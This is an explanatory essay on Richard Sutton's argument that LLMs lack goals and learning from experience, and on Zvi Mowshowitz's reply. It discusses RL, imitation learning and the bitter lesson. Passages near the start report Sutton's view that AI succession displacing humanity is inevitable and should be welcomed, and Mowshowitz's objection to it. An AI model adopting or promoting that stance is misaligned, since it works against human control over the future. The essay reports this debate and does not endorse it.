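# Zvi Mowshowitz's reply to Richard Sutton on large language models and AI succession

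## What Sutton said and how Zvi answered

Richard Sutton is a computer scientist at the University of Alberta and one of the founders of reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a system learns by trying actions and adjusting them to obtain more reward. In September 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in the interview *Richard Sutton*, that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals, have no goals, do not learn from experience and are the wrong starting point for building intelligence. Towards the end he added that "succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans" is inevitable, and he encouraged people to think positively about it. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz answered with a long commentary that disputes both positions but grants part of each. The two positions are independent, so someone could agree with Sutton about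 LLMs and still dread succession.

### The two men

Sutton's first degree was in psychology. As a Stanford undergraduate in the mid-1970s, he searched the library for work on learning and machine intelligence and found little that he wanted. He recalled in Communications of the ACM's *A Rewarding Line of Work* that the field was "mostly learning from examples", whereas animals "do things to get rewards". He made nearly the same complaint about LLMs half a century later.

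In 1978 Sutton began working with Andrew Barto at the University of Massachusetts at Amherst. In a series of papers from the 1980s onwards, they developed a general mathematical framework and algorithms for learning from reward. The computing society ACM (2025) gave them the 2024 Turing Award for this work, singling out temporal difference learning as their foremost contribution and listing policy-gradient methods among the others. Their 1998 textbook is still the standard one. Sutton has since cofounded the company Oak Lab to build agents that keep learning from their own experience, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

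Many people who have never opened the textbook know Sutton for a short essay, *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). In it, he argued that over seventy years of AI research, general methods that exploit computation have beaten everything else by a large margin. Computation keeps getting cheaper, he wrote, but researchers tend to work as if the amount available were constant, so they rely on their knowledge of the problem. Building that knowledge into a system helps at first and feels satisfying, but later the approach levels off and even holds back progress. Sutton described a recurring pattern in which a rival approach then breaks through by scaling up search and learning, the two methods he thought could grow with computation more or less without limit.

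Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In chess, a computer using massive search beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go about twenty years later, with the addition of learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical models overtook systems built around phonemes and the human vocal tract. The lesson is bitter because researchers had favoured the methods that lost. Sutton concluded that AI agents should be able to discover as people do, not merely contain what people have already discovered.

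Mowshowitz, by contrast, is described by Clearer Thinking, a podcast that has had him as a guest, as a former professional trader, a game designer and competitor, and a startup founder. He writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, which in recent years has consisted largely of very long weekly updates on AI. He also often works through other people's podcasts claim by claim. When he did this with the economist Tyler Cowen's conversation with Patel, Cowen called the result "very long, very detailed, and very good" in Marginal Revolution's *Zvi Mowshowitz covers my podcast with Dwarkesh Patel* (2024). In the passage Cowen excerpted, Mowshowitz complains that Cowen misreads people.

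### How a language model comes about, and what reinforcement learning is

An LLM is a neural network, consisting of a very large set of stored numbers, called weights, and a procedure that uses them to turn input text into output text. Developers make one in stages, starting with pretraining. They cut a huge body of mostly human-made text into word fragments (tokens) and run the network over it. The network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure nudges the weights so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. Training usually minimizes a penalty of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the true token. If the text is "the capital of France is Paris" and the network gave "Paris" a probability of 0.2, the penalty is about 1.6; at 0.9 it would be about 0.1. After trillions of such steps, the weights hold whatever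 helped predict the next token, including grammar, many facts, and how people usually do things.

Pretraining produces a system that continues text. Developers train it further to make it a useful assistant, and much of that training is reinforcement learning (RL), Sutton's field. ChatGPT's second training phase used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of the answers supply the reward. ACM counted it as a major achievement of the field when announcing Sutton's prize. Developers now also train LLMs on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, rewarding correct answers.

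Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, tried to explain why this works so well in a discussion that Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*. According to 张 (Zhang) in *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, Millidge said that learning from worked examples makes a model match every token, including the many that don't matter, while RL gives it one bit, right or wrong, and so amplifies the signal that matters. He added that an intermediate stage of training on synthetic reasoning data has already taken the model about 80% of the way before RL starts.

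A model's weights normally stay fixed once it is in use. Anything it learns in a conversation is stored in its context, the text it is currently processing, and is lost when that context is cleared.

RL doesn't require text. An agent in some *state*, such as a position on a chessboard, takes an *action*. The world then moves to a new state and returns a *reward*, a number that reflects how well the agent is doing. The agent's rule for choosing actions in each state is its *policy*, and it learns by changing that policy to increase its total reward over the long run. The agent doesn't need to know in advance how the world works or where the rewards are.

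The trouble is that rewards often come late. A chess player wins or loses only at the end, and has to work out which of forty moves deserved the credit. Temporal difference learning deals with this through a *value function*, *V*, a learned estimate of how much reward will follow from a given state. After each step from state *s* to state *s′* with reward *r*, the agent computes

δ = *r* + γ*V*(*s′*) − *V*(*s*)

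where γ is a discount, at most 1, on later rewards. The quantity δ measures how much better or worse things have turned out than the agent expected a moment ago. Suppose a program puts its chances of winning at 0.5, captures a piece, and now puts them at 0.7. The game is not over, so *r* is 0, and with γ at 1 the difference is 0.2. The program raises its estimate for the earlier position and becomes more likely to play that kind of move again. Sutton used the same example with Patel, and extended it to a founder who works ten years for a payout and takes encouragement from each sign of progress. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, shifting it towards actions that led to more reward, and most RL on language models belongs to this family.

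In Sutton's full picture, an agent has a policy, a value function, perception and a transition model. Perception builds the agent's sense of what state it is in, and the transition model is its belief about what its actions will cause. The agent learns the transition model from everything it senses, of which reward is a small but, he says, crucial part. Sutton wants to reserve the word "model" for the transition model and told Patel he was uncomfortable with calling every network a model. So when he denies that LLMs have a world model, he means they lack something that predicts the consequences of actions and corrects itself against what actually happens.

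### Sutton's case against starting from language models

The Dwarkesh Podcast's *Richard Sutton* (2025) went out on 26 September and runs for an hour and six minutes. Sutton did not lay out his case as a list, and he returned to some points several times, but it comes to something like this:

1. Intelligence requires goals. Sutton likes the definition of John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, that intelligence is "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals". Without goals there is only a system that behaves.
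2. LLMs have no goals. Patel suggested that their goal is to predict the next token. Sutton replied that this does not count, because predicting tokens does not change the world they come from.
3. LLMs mimic people and do not predict the world. They learn from examples of what a person did in some situation, so they can predict what a person would say. In Sutton's view that falls well short of predicting what will happen.
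4. LLMs do not learn from what happens to them. When events go against expectation, an agent ought to change, and an LLM in use makes no such adjustment. It learned from training data, a thing it will never meet again in the course of its ordinary operation.
5. LLMs are therefore the wrong starting point, and systems that learn from experience will overtake them.

Sutton uses "experience" to mean an agent's own unbroken stream of sensations, actions and rewards, which lasts as long as the agent does. The agent's knowledge consists of claims about that stream (if I do this, that will follow), so it can test them against the stream at any moment and keep learning. In his view, RL systems already work this way, though on a smaller scale than he wants. He thinks an agent has to keep learning because the world is too large for anyone to teach it everything beforehand, an idea he calls the big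 world hypothesis. A new employee, for example, becomes useful by learning about particular clients and colleagues, which nobody could have put into a training set.

Sutton's notion of ground truth links his claims about goals to his final conclusion. Patel raised a view common among people who build LLMs, that pretraining supplies a good *prior*, a set of sensible first guesses that later learning from experience can build on. Sutton disagreed. He said that a prior is a first belief about what is true or right, and that nothing in the LLM setup determines the right thing to say, whereas in RL the right action is the one that brings reward. This argument works well for pretraining alone, but much less well for a model that has since had RL on problems with checkable answers. Sutton himself allowed that a system working on mathematics can have the goal of finding a proof.

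The last step also doesn't follow from the first four alone. When asked why one couldn't start with an LLM and add learning from experience later, Sutton agreed that starting with human knowledge isn't a bad idea in principle. But he said that in practice "it has always turned out to be bad", and guessed that researchers become psychologically attached to the human-knowledge approach. This is the bitter lesson again, a generalisation from the history of the field, so a reader could accept everything he says about today's LLMs and still doubt that the pattern will hold this time.

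The phrase that most people remember from the episode, that LLMs are a "dead end", comes from the title, Patel's introduction and the first section heading. Sutton doesn't say it in the episode. He says that trying to get by without a goal, or a sense of better and worse, is "exactly starting in the wrong place". The difference affects what would count as evidence against him. If LLMs were a dead end, we would expect them to stall, so every new thing they manage is evidence against that claim. Calling them the wrong starting point compares them with another route that nobody has yet taken to the same scale, and their successes bear on that comparison much less directly. In the same interview, Sutton calls their command of language surprising and impressive. The title is stronger than what he said but not a wild distortion, since he does raise the possibility that LLMs will hit the limits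 of their data.

In the introduction to the episode, Patel summarizes the case more narrowly than the list above and leaves out goals. In his summary, LLMs cannot learn on the job, so at some point the field will need a new architecture that allows continual learning, meaning learning while a system is in use. A separate training phase will then be unnecessary. About a week after the episode, Patel (2025) said in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* that he now understood Sutton's perspective much better than he had while they were talking.

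### Mowshowitz's reply

Mowshowitz published his commentary in the autumn of 2025, soon after the interview. He meant to follow his usual podcast format of paraphrasing the speaker point by point and nesting his own comments underneath, but by his own account the post "turned largely into me quoting Sutton and then expressing my mind boggling". He also warned that much of the interesting material was in the back-and-forth, which he found impossible to excerpt, and suggested following along with the transcript. This is good advice, because Sutton's remarks make more sense with the four-part agent in mind than they do one at a time.

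Mowshowitz thinks Sutton has a reasonable hypothesis. He agrees that a different architecture, one that learns continually through interaction with the real world, would be interesting to try and might turn out to be a better approach to AI. But he rejects Sutton's account of LLMs, which strikes him as "deeply confused". Sutton's words do not seem to him to match their definitions or their common use, and he does not follow several distinctions that Sutton treats as important. He suspects a kind of essentialism, in which LLMs can never do a thing because they lack some supposedly necessary property.

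Mowshowitz accepts that Sutton might be right to hope for systems that learn continually from the world. He rejects as absurd the claims that LLMs are not intelligent and have no goals, and he objects to what he takes to be Sutton's view that feedback from digital systems does not count. Sutton also denies that imitation plays any basic part in how people learn, and Mowshowitz answers in a section heading, "Humans Do Imitation Learning". He replies "So do humans" to the complaint that current architectures generalise poorly to situations unlike their training.

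Mowshowitz calls Sutton a successionist, someone who thinks it acceptable or good for AI to take over from humanity as the dominant intelligence, but the two disagree less about succession than that label suggests. Mowshowitz credits Sutton with saying repeatedly that futures dominated by AI could be good or bad and that people should choose carefully which ones to steer towards, and he agrees with that. They disagree about whether AI dominance is the only possible future. Sutton argues that it is, starting from the premise that humanity has no unified view of how to run the world. Mowshowitz does not think anyone should accept that humans will always be unable to coordinate.

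## Do language models have goals and make predictions?

Sutton quoted John McCarthy's definition of intelligence to Patel but left off its last three words. In *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) wrote of the ability to achieve goals "in the world". Those words would have helped Sutton's case, because predicting the next token of a stored text does not change the text. A system that does only this achieves nothing in the world, however well it predicts. Patel granted during the interview that next-token prediction is not a goal about anything external, though he still called it a goal.

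Sutton's denial that LLMs have any ground truth depends on his claim that they have no goals, since without a goal no answer is better than another. Suppose someone types "Where should I eat in Edmonton?" into a network that has had only pretraining. It might continue with the name of a restaurant, a second question, or a complaint about parking. All of these follow such questions in human text, and pretraining pushes the network to match how often each one does. Nothing in pretraining makes the restaurant the right answer, so Sutton has a point about networks that have had no other training.

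McCarthy's article gives less support to the flat claim that LLMs are not intelligent. He wrote that people, many animals and some machines have varying kinds and degrees of intelligence, and that "Is this machine intelligent or not?" isn't a proper yes-or-no question. He thought programs that perform impressively using well-understood mechanisms should count as "somewhat intelligent". Sutton likewise said that the ability to achieve goals comes in degrees and that "it's not binary", in a conversation with Stephen Hanson, a researcher with a background in animal behaviour, published as AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021).

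### What counts as having a goal

If intelligence comes in degrees, Sutton's denial depends on the meaning of "goal", which he has written about. Matuschak, in *Rich Sutton*, summarizes a 2016 essay in which Sutton asks whether a thermostat has a goal. His answer borrows from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Someone who lives in the house does best to think of the thermostat as trying to hold a temperature, while a technician repairing it does better to think about its parts. Whether the thermostat has a goal therefore depends partly on who is looking at it and why. Sutton developed the idea in a 2020 paper, *John McCarthy's definition of intelligence*, where he counts a system as having a goal if people understand it more usefully through its outcomes than through its mechanisms.

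By that test, many LLMs in use today have goals. Suppose a coding agent, an LLM that can edit files and run programs, is told to make a failing test pass. An observer can predict what it will do over the next ten minutes by assuming that it will keep editing until the test passes, whereas tracing the arithmetic through billions of weights would be hopeless. This approach works less well for a bare pretrained network, which will continue a proof or a shopping list, depending on the text it is given. Sutton's "no goal" is therefore a fair description of the pretrained network but, by his own criterion, a poor description of the coding agent.

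Sutton could reply that a standard a thermostat can meet is a low one. When Hanson gave the example of a furnace that keeps a room warm, Sutton told him that holding a temperature and maximising reward are in one way opposites. A system that holds a temperature drives an error to zero and "is told what to do", whereas a reward maximiser has to work that out. Pretraining resembles the furnace in this respect, since the text supplies the correct token every time. This difference seems to matter more to Sutton than the word "goal" does, and the objection from his own essays doesn't undermine it.

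### Mowshowitz's charge of essentialism

Mowshowitz does not discuss any of this. He objects to Sutton's use of words and suspects essentialism. He also has in mind a familiar exchange in which a critic says that LLMs can never do X because they don't do Y. Someone then points to an LLM doing X, and often Y as well, and the critic ignores the example.

Whether the charge holds depends on what X is. If X is "be intelligent" and the critic defines intelligence as requiring goals, then no performance by a system without goals could ever count, and showing him more performances is pointless. One reader of Mowshowitz's post imagined an extreme case, a computer that can output anything an intelligent human can but is stipulated not to be intelligent. The reader compared it to the philosophers' zombie, a being that behaves like a person but has no inner experience. The example shows that, under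 such a definition, whether a system counts as intelligent no longer indicates what it can do, but it doesn't show that the definition is false.

If X is something anyone can check, such as repairing a program or proving a new theorem, the charge is persuasive because there are examples to cite. In 2025 Sutton was mostly talking about the other sort of X, which depends on how terms are defined. Mowshowitz's reply therefore rejects Sutton's definitions without refuting the claims he makes with them.

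He can reasonably reject them, and most people would agree with how he uses the words. But a reader who adopts McCarthy's definition and finds no goal in a pure predictor has not yet made a mistake.

Several other readers of the post engaged more with the substance. One pointed out that the goals in McCarthy's definition need not be the intelligent agent's own, since an intelligent servant is conceivable. Sutton can't easily reject this, because he told Patel that the reward function in RL is arbitrary. He gave the examples of winning for a chess program and perhaps nuts for a squirrel. The chess program's goal comes from its designers, and the squirrel's comes from evolution. McCarthy describes planning programs in his own article as starting from general facts, the particular situation "and a statement of a goal", which somebody has to supply.

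Another reader argued that reward is unnecessary. In active inference, a theory from neuroscience, an agent perceives and acts so as to reduce its prediction errors. The reader said that a system with Sutton's prediction errors but no reward would still learn powerful abstractions and a model of the world, because it has to compress its data. Sutton partly agrees, since his transition model learns from everything the agent senses and only marginally from reward. But to choose between actions, an agent also has to prefer some predicted futures to others. Active inference builds these preferences into the predictions, and they look a lot like a goal.

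### Predicting words and predicting events

*The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, from the newsletter AGI Friday, uses a medical example to dispute the claim that LLMs predict only what people say and not what will happen. A doctor records that a bat farmer came in with a cough and then spiked a fever. Predicting the words "spikes a fever" before reading them is much harder than writing them down after watching it happen. A weak model can rely on how often "cough" and "fever" appear together, but to keep improving, a network eventually has to build something like a theory of the disease.

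This is a good reply to the claim that predicting text is only mimicry.

The argument shows that training pushes a network towards a world model, but not how far any particular network has got. Case notes also record treatments and their results, so a network can learn the consequences of actions from them. However, Sutton wants an agent to learn the consequences of its own actions, and the treatments in the notes were given by other people.

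The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026), argues more broadly that saying LLMs "just" predict tokens confuses how a system came about with what it does. Evolution selected humans for survival and reproduction, but people doing arithmetic aren't thinking about reproduction. He adds that brains also learn largely by predicting the next piece of sensory data and correcting their errors. His best evidence is a study by Anthropic researchers of how their LLM, Claude, predicts where a line of text will break. They found that the network represents positions in the line as points on helices in a six-dimensional space and compares them by rotation. Predicting a line break is a next-token task, but nobody would guess this mechanism from the training objective.

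Alexander's comparison with the brain is a weaker reply to Sutton than to people who think prediction is trivial, because Sutton does not object to learning by prediction. An animal's next sensation depends partly on what it has just done, but nothing the network does changes the next word of a stored document.

Patel said that one can ask an LLM what a user is likely to reply. Sutton agreed that it would answer well, but denied that this was a prediction "in the substantive sense", because the LLM would not change if something else happened. He is asking for two separate things, an expectation and a correction when the expectation fails.

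Suppose a network in training gives "Tuesday" a probability of 0.1 of being the next word, and the next word is "Tuesday". The penalty is −ln(0.1), about 2.3. Training then raises the network's score for "Tuesday" in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave the word. Here 1 − *p* is 0.9, but it would have been only 0.1 if the network had given "Tuesday" a probability of 0.9. If the adjustment raises the probability to 0.11, the penalty for the same sentence will be about 2.2 next time.

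Now a user types that sentence to the finished model. The network can compute the same probability, and an engineer could read off the same 2.3, but the weights don't change, so "Tuesday" will get a probability of 0.1 again in a new conversation. Within the current conversation, though, the word stays in the context and everything the model writes afterwards depends on it, so a model that learns that the meeting is on Tuesday will plan for Tuesday.

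Sutton's claim that LLMs make no changes in response to what happens is true of their weights, but their behaviour does change. Patel gave the example of a model that starts on a mathematics problem, detects that its approach is misguided and begins again. Sutton responded by restating his claim. His cofounder Khurram Javed was more precise when he and Sutton spoke to Sequoia Capital in 2026, saying that new context changes the model's state but that the weights need to be able to change as well.

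Patel also asked whether next-token prediction is already a case of making a prediction and updating on surprise. Sutton replied that the next token is an action, what the model should say, rather than the world's response. This is true of the model's own words in a chat. In pretraining, however, the network predicts both sides of recorded conversations, including how people respond to what others say. That comes close to the prediction Sutton says is missing.

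### An LLM that proves theorems

The claim that there is no goal and no right answer is much harder to defend for an LLM trained with RL on proofs a computer can check. Lean is a language for writing such proofs, and its checker accepts a proof only if every step is valid. A very easy example is the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even. If the numbers are 2*m* and 2*n*, the model has to find a whole number *k* such that 2*m* + 2*n* = 2*k*.

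In Sutton's vocabulary, the *state* is the theorem, the proof so far, and whatever Lean reports as still unproved. The *action* is the next step the model writes. If the model proposes *k* = *mn*, Lean returns an error, but if it proposes *k* = *m* + *n*, the equation holds and Lean accepts the proof. The *reward* is 1 for a complete proof that Lean accepts and 0 for anything else.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts to prove a theorem and one succeeds. The average reward is 0.125. A common policy-gradient method compares each attempt with that average, so the successful one scores +0.875 and each failure −0.125. Training then makes the steps of the successful attempt more likely and those of the failures slightly less likely, so the model learns what works from its own attempts, without being shown a proof of the theorem.

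Sutton's objection that language models have no goal mostly fails for a model writing proofs in Lean, because the model's actions change the state of the proof and Lean checks whether they are correct. Sutton also told Patel that where there is a definition of the right action, people can supply prior knowledge about it and then check whether it is correct. Lean provides that check, so the model's guesses from pretraining count as prior knowledge by his own standard. In his follow-up, Patel argued that today's models get a good deal of RL on ground truth, which makes Sutton's strict criticism less applicable than it sounds.

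When Patel brought up the models that had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton replied that mathematics is different. He said it is computational and resembles standard planning, whereas the consequences of actions in the physical world have to be learned. He granted that in mathematics LLMs can have the goal of finding a proof, and said "they are in some way given that goal". If "given" is supposed to make the goal less real, the example of the intelligent servant is a sufficient reply. The distinction between known and unknown rules is a more serious objection. Lean's rules are fixed and the computer applies them perfectly, so the model never has to discover how its world works.

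### What reinforcement learning adds

One could still suspect that the RL in this example adds little to imitation, and that the model only picks out proofs it had already absorbed from human text. The suspicion is worth taking seriously because each episode provides so little information. Patel estimates that an LLM learns about one bit from the outcome of an episode, which can run to tens of thousands of tokens. One bit is the most that a right-or-wrong verdict can provide. When the model succeeds only once in a hundred attempts, the average falls to about 0.08 bits, because most attempts fail, as expected, and an expected result provides almost no new information.

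Researchers test the suspicion by giving the base model, which has had no RL, many attempts at each problem. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has about a 92% chance (1 − 0.99²⁵⁶) of solving it at least once in 256 tries. If RL then raises its success rate on a single try to 90%, the model will seem transformed to users, even though it could already solve the problem occasionally.

Yue and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* Their RL-trained models solved more problems than the base models when each model had one attempt, but the base models solved more when given enough attempts. In *ProRL*, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model for much longer on a wider mix of tasks. It solved some problems that its base model failed no matter how many attempts the base model had.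 The two results may be compatible if short training mainly makes a model more reliable on problems it can already solve and longer training lets it solve new ones.

Even the less flattering result does little to support Sutton's position on goals, because a system that reliably picks the one proof in a hundred that works is doing what a goal is supposed to make a system do. The result is more relevant to his suspicion that human knowledge sets a ceiling.

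### Sutton's 2026 account of discovery

Sutton later drew a different distinction in a 2026 speech, "AI Creativity and Discovery". He described discovery as variation, evaluation and selective retention: a system generates options, tests them and keeps what works. He finds the same process in evolution, the scientific method, planning, search and reinforcement learning. The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* reports that he thinks ordinary generative AI is weakest at evaluation. It produces variations but cannot tell which of the new ones are good, so it loses the valuable ones. He illustrated this with an old joke about a paper whose good parts are not novel and whose novel parts are not good.

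The exceptions he named include AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover, and Claude Code, a coding agent built on an LLM. He called such systems "capable of true creativity and true discovery". Both can test their output against something outside the network. AlphaProof uses a proof checker, and Claude Code can run its code on a computer to see whether it fails. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is also on his list but fits less well, because it learned mainly from structures that laboratories had already worked out, much as an LLM learns from text.

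This criticism is much narrower than saying that LLMs have no goals. It now applies only to models that do not evaluate their own output while they run. An LLM with a verifier, search or RL can be exempt. Sutton had already allowed for this in 2025, when he treated mathematics as a separate case, so he has not simply reversed himself. But the criticism no longer covers many of the systems that people call LLMs and that Mowshowitz was defending. Sutton also told Sequoia Capital that fluent language is "20 percent or a quarter of intelligence", which treats intelligence as a matter of degree, as McCarthy thought it should be.

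In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and the proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), quoted Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

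The proof is the X that the charge of essentialism needed, because anyone can check it and no human text contained it. It shows that a system built on an LLM can do more than repeat what people already know, and in this case the novel part was also the good part. The proof fits Sutton's 2026 account just as well, since Lean can test every step. Alpöge guided the approach for much of the way, so the proof is weaker evidence about whether an LLM could set such a goal for itself.

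It also doesn't affect Sutton's distinction between mathematics and the empirical world. He told Sequoia Capital that the field can plan where it already knows the rules, as in Go or Lean, but has no system that learns a model of its world and then plans with it. As stated, this claim is too strong, because MuZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned a model of the games it played and used that model to plan its moves. Javed immediately narrowed the claim to models built on abstractions the system discovered for itself, such as the private terms in which an elite athlete thinks about a movement.

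## Imitation, experience and learning during use

Javed's elite athletes also have coaches, and most of them spent years watching other athletes. Perhaps the sharpest dispute in the 2025 interview was over how much of a skill comes from copying. Training a network on what people wrote looks like a natural way to begin if people learn largely by imitation, and an odd one otherwise.

### How children and animals learn

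When Patel suggested that children start by imitating the people around them, Sutton replied "No, of course not" and asked about the first six months. He sees infants waving their hands and moving their eyes without anyone giving them a target for those movements. An infant may want to make the same sound as its mother, but nothing shows it what to do with its tongue. In his view there is "no basic animal learning process called imitation", only prediction and trial and error.

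Sutton and Javed made the point more clearly to Sequoia Capital in 2026. They said a pupil can hear that the capital of France is Paris, but has to find the muscle movements that produce the word. Javed added that if he moved his mouth and vocal cords exactly as Sutton does, he would make a different sound.

This is a good argument about supervised learning in the technical sense, where training supplies the correct output for every input. Text supplies the correct token for an LLM to output, but no one can supply the muscle movements a child needs to make a sound. Children can still copy constantly, using trial and error to reproduce the sounds they hear.

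Songbirds learn to sing through both imitation and practice. A white-crowned sparrow hears adults sing and later practises until its own song resembles theirs. Konishi (1965) deafened sparrows that had heard adult song but had not yet practised, and they never sang normally. The bird has to hear and correct its own attempts, as Sutton would expect, but it corrects them towards the adult song it heard earlier.

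The evidence on newborns supports Sutton more than his tone might suggest. Meltzoff and Moore (1977) reported that infants two to three weeks old copied adults who stuck out their tongues, and textbooks repeated the finding for decades. But Oostenbroek and colleagues (2016) followed 106 infants through their first nine weeks and found no sign that they imitated any of the gestures tested.

Older children imitate to excess. The Dish's *Natural-Born Copycats* (2014) describes experiments by a psychologist, Lyons, in which an adult got a toy out of a jar after pointless steps, such as tapping the jar with a feather. Children copied the exact sequence between 75 and 94 per cent of the time, even when the experimenters had forbidden the pointless steps. Lyons considers this rational, because working out how an object functions takes knowledge that a small child lacks. Chimpanzees are more selective.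 Horner and Whiten (2005) demonstrated a puzzle box to young chimpanzees and children, and included one useless step. When the box was transparent, so the step was visibly useless, the chimpanzees tended to skip it, while the children kept doing it.

Patel's main counterexample came from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. Hunting a seal in the Arctic involves making bait, finding the animal and preparing the meat so that it doesn't poison anyone, and no individual could reason out the whole procedure. People learn it by copying their elders and perhaps adjusting a step or two. Sutton agreed, but called this kind of learning "a small thing on top of basic trial-and-error learning".

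Sutton and Patel agreed on more of the facts than the exchange suggests, but disagreed about which ones matter to someone building an AI. Sutton thinks understanding a squirrel would take us almost all the way to understanding human intelligence, with language as "a small veneer on the surface". Patel wants to know what lets people, unlike squirrels, go to the moon. By 2026 Sutton was attributing up to a quarter of intelligence to language, a larger share than "a small veneer" implies.

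The squirrel is also an imperfect example for Sutton, because squirrels can learn by watching each other. In *Observational Learning and the Feeding Behavior of the Red Squirrel*, Weigl and Hanson (1980) found that squirrels that had watched an experienced one eat hickory nuts handled the nuts more efficiently than squirrels that had not. Animals also don't start from nothing. In *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy pointed out that a newborn zebra stands and follows its mother within minutes, far too soon to have learned how by trial and error. That ability comes from evolution, and Karpathy regards pretraining as a crude substitute for evolution.

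Mowshowitz's heading, "Humans Do Imitation Learning", is therefore right about people past early infancy, and Sutton's flat denial is wrong. But this doesn't mean that people learn the way LLMs do in pretraining. A child who copies a word still has to try saying it and hear the result, which is the part of learning that Sutton cares about.

### Human data and the bitter lesson

Sutton told Sequoia Capital that LLMs are both a positive and a negative example of the bitter lesson. They turned enormous amounts of computation into ability, which fits the lesson, but they did it by absorbing human knowledge, which goes against it, and the supply of text is finite. The negative half still rests on a forecast that systems learning from their own experience will overtake LLMs.

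He models the forecast on the game of Go. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to predict the moves of strong human players and then improved by playing against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, began with random moves and used no human games. Silver and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, reported that it won all 100 games against the version that had played Lee. A similar network that they trained on human games predicted professionals' moves better but played worse. AlphaZero later extended the method to chess and shogi.

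This is very strong evidence that human data can hold a system back, but Go is a very favourable case for learning without it. A computer can simulate the game perfectly and with little computation. Every game also produces a winner, so a program playing random moves against itself still wins about half the time and can learn from the results immediately.

A network with no pretraining would almost never write a correct proof. Suppose it chooses at random from 50,000 tokens and the shortest correct proof is 20 tokens long. Its chance of writing that proof is 1 in 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁻⁹⁴. If every attempt scores 0, no attempt beats the average, so training changes nothing. Pretraining makes the first successes likely enough to happen. Patel made this argument in his follow-up of 4 October 2025, saying that nobody yet knows how to get a model to win Olympiad medals or build whole applications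 by RL from scratch.

Patel borrowed an analogy from Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence and who had compared pretraining data to fossil fuels. Fossil fuels will run out, Patel said, but burning them was not a dead end, because civilisation could not have gone straight from water wheels to solar panels. Likewise, AlphaGo was superhuman even though it started from human games. Patel took this to mean that human data isn't necessarily harmful but stops helping much at sufficient scale.

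Rigby, in *The Bitter Lesson’s Btter Lessons (opinion piece)*, estimates how much computation starting from nothing might take. Evolution took perhaps 10⁵⁰ operations to reach human intelligence, compared with about 10²⁶ to train an LLM. The gap is striking but has little bearing on Sutton's plans, because he wants to design a learning algorithm, not rerun evolution.

Patel also argued that imitation and RL are not really different in kind. He described next-token prediction as RL with episodes one token long, in which the model guesses and gets a reward for guessing well. The mathematics supports him up to a point. If the reward is 1 for the correct token and 0 otherwise, the expected reward is *p*, the probability the model gives to that token. RL therefore follows the gradient of *p*, and pretraining follows the gradient of ln *p*. Since

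∇*p* = *p* ∇ln *p*

the two point in the same direction and differ only in size. When *p* is 0.001, the RL step is a thousand times smaller, which is why being told the answer teaches so much faster than guessing. Sutton's objection survives the equation, because in both versions the right answer is whatever a person wrote.

In longer episodes, it is hard to decide which steps deserve the reward. Temporal difference learning, Sutton's own method, does this well. In his chess example, a capture that raises the estimated chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.7 gets +0.2 immediately. Suppose the program later blunders, the estimate falls from 0.7 to 0.1, and it loses. The blunder gets −0.6 and the final loss −0.1. The three errors add up to −0.5, and the blunder gets most of the penalty. A method that waits for the result would compare 0 with the original 0.5 and give the capture −0.5, although it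 was a good move. RL that scores a language model's attempts as a whole has the same weakness, since it discourages every step of a failed proof, including the sound ones.

Sutton told Patel that AlphaZero used temporal difference learning and AlphaGo did not. But the published AlphaZero, like AlphaGo, trained its value estimates on the final results of games, so its success is stronger evidence for learning without human games than for temporal difference learning.

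Developers hope to get past the limits of human text with synthetic data. Sutton calls this "a big mistake" because, under his big world hypothesis, a program that generates data describes only a small world. Javed added that people still have to decide which synthetic data are good. Experts would first have to work out the right simulation for a drone that navigates by echolocation, whereas the drone could collect its own experience just by flying.

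Sonya Huang of Sequoia brought up self-driving cars, which some companies train mainly in simulation and then adjust for real roads. Javed replied that engineers had to keep comparing the simulator with the road and repairing it, and asked why the agent shouldn't do that itself. The question is fair, but cars trained this way do drive. His reply shows that simulation takes a lot of human labour, but it doesn't show that using it is a mistake.

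The bitter lesson is the weakest part of the forecast, as Sutton acknowledged. When Patel asked whether it would still hold once AI systems do the research, Sutton called it an observation about one 70-year period and said "it doesn't necessarily have to apply to the next 70 years". Patel expects that learning from scratch will probably win in the end, but he thinks LLMs will reach human-level general intelligence first and then build successors along the lines Sutton describes, so the two disagree mainly about the order of events.

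### Generalisation and forgetting

Generalisation means that training in one situation affects behaviour in others, and Sutton stresses that this effect can be good or bad. He told Patel that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors, will solve the problems it is given, but that "there's nothing in the algorithms" to make the solution work well in other situations. When networks do generalise well, he credits the researchers for tinkering until they got that result.

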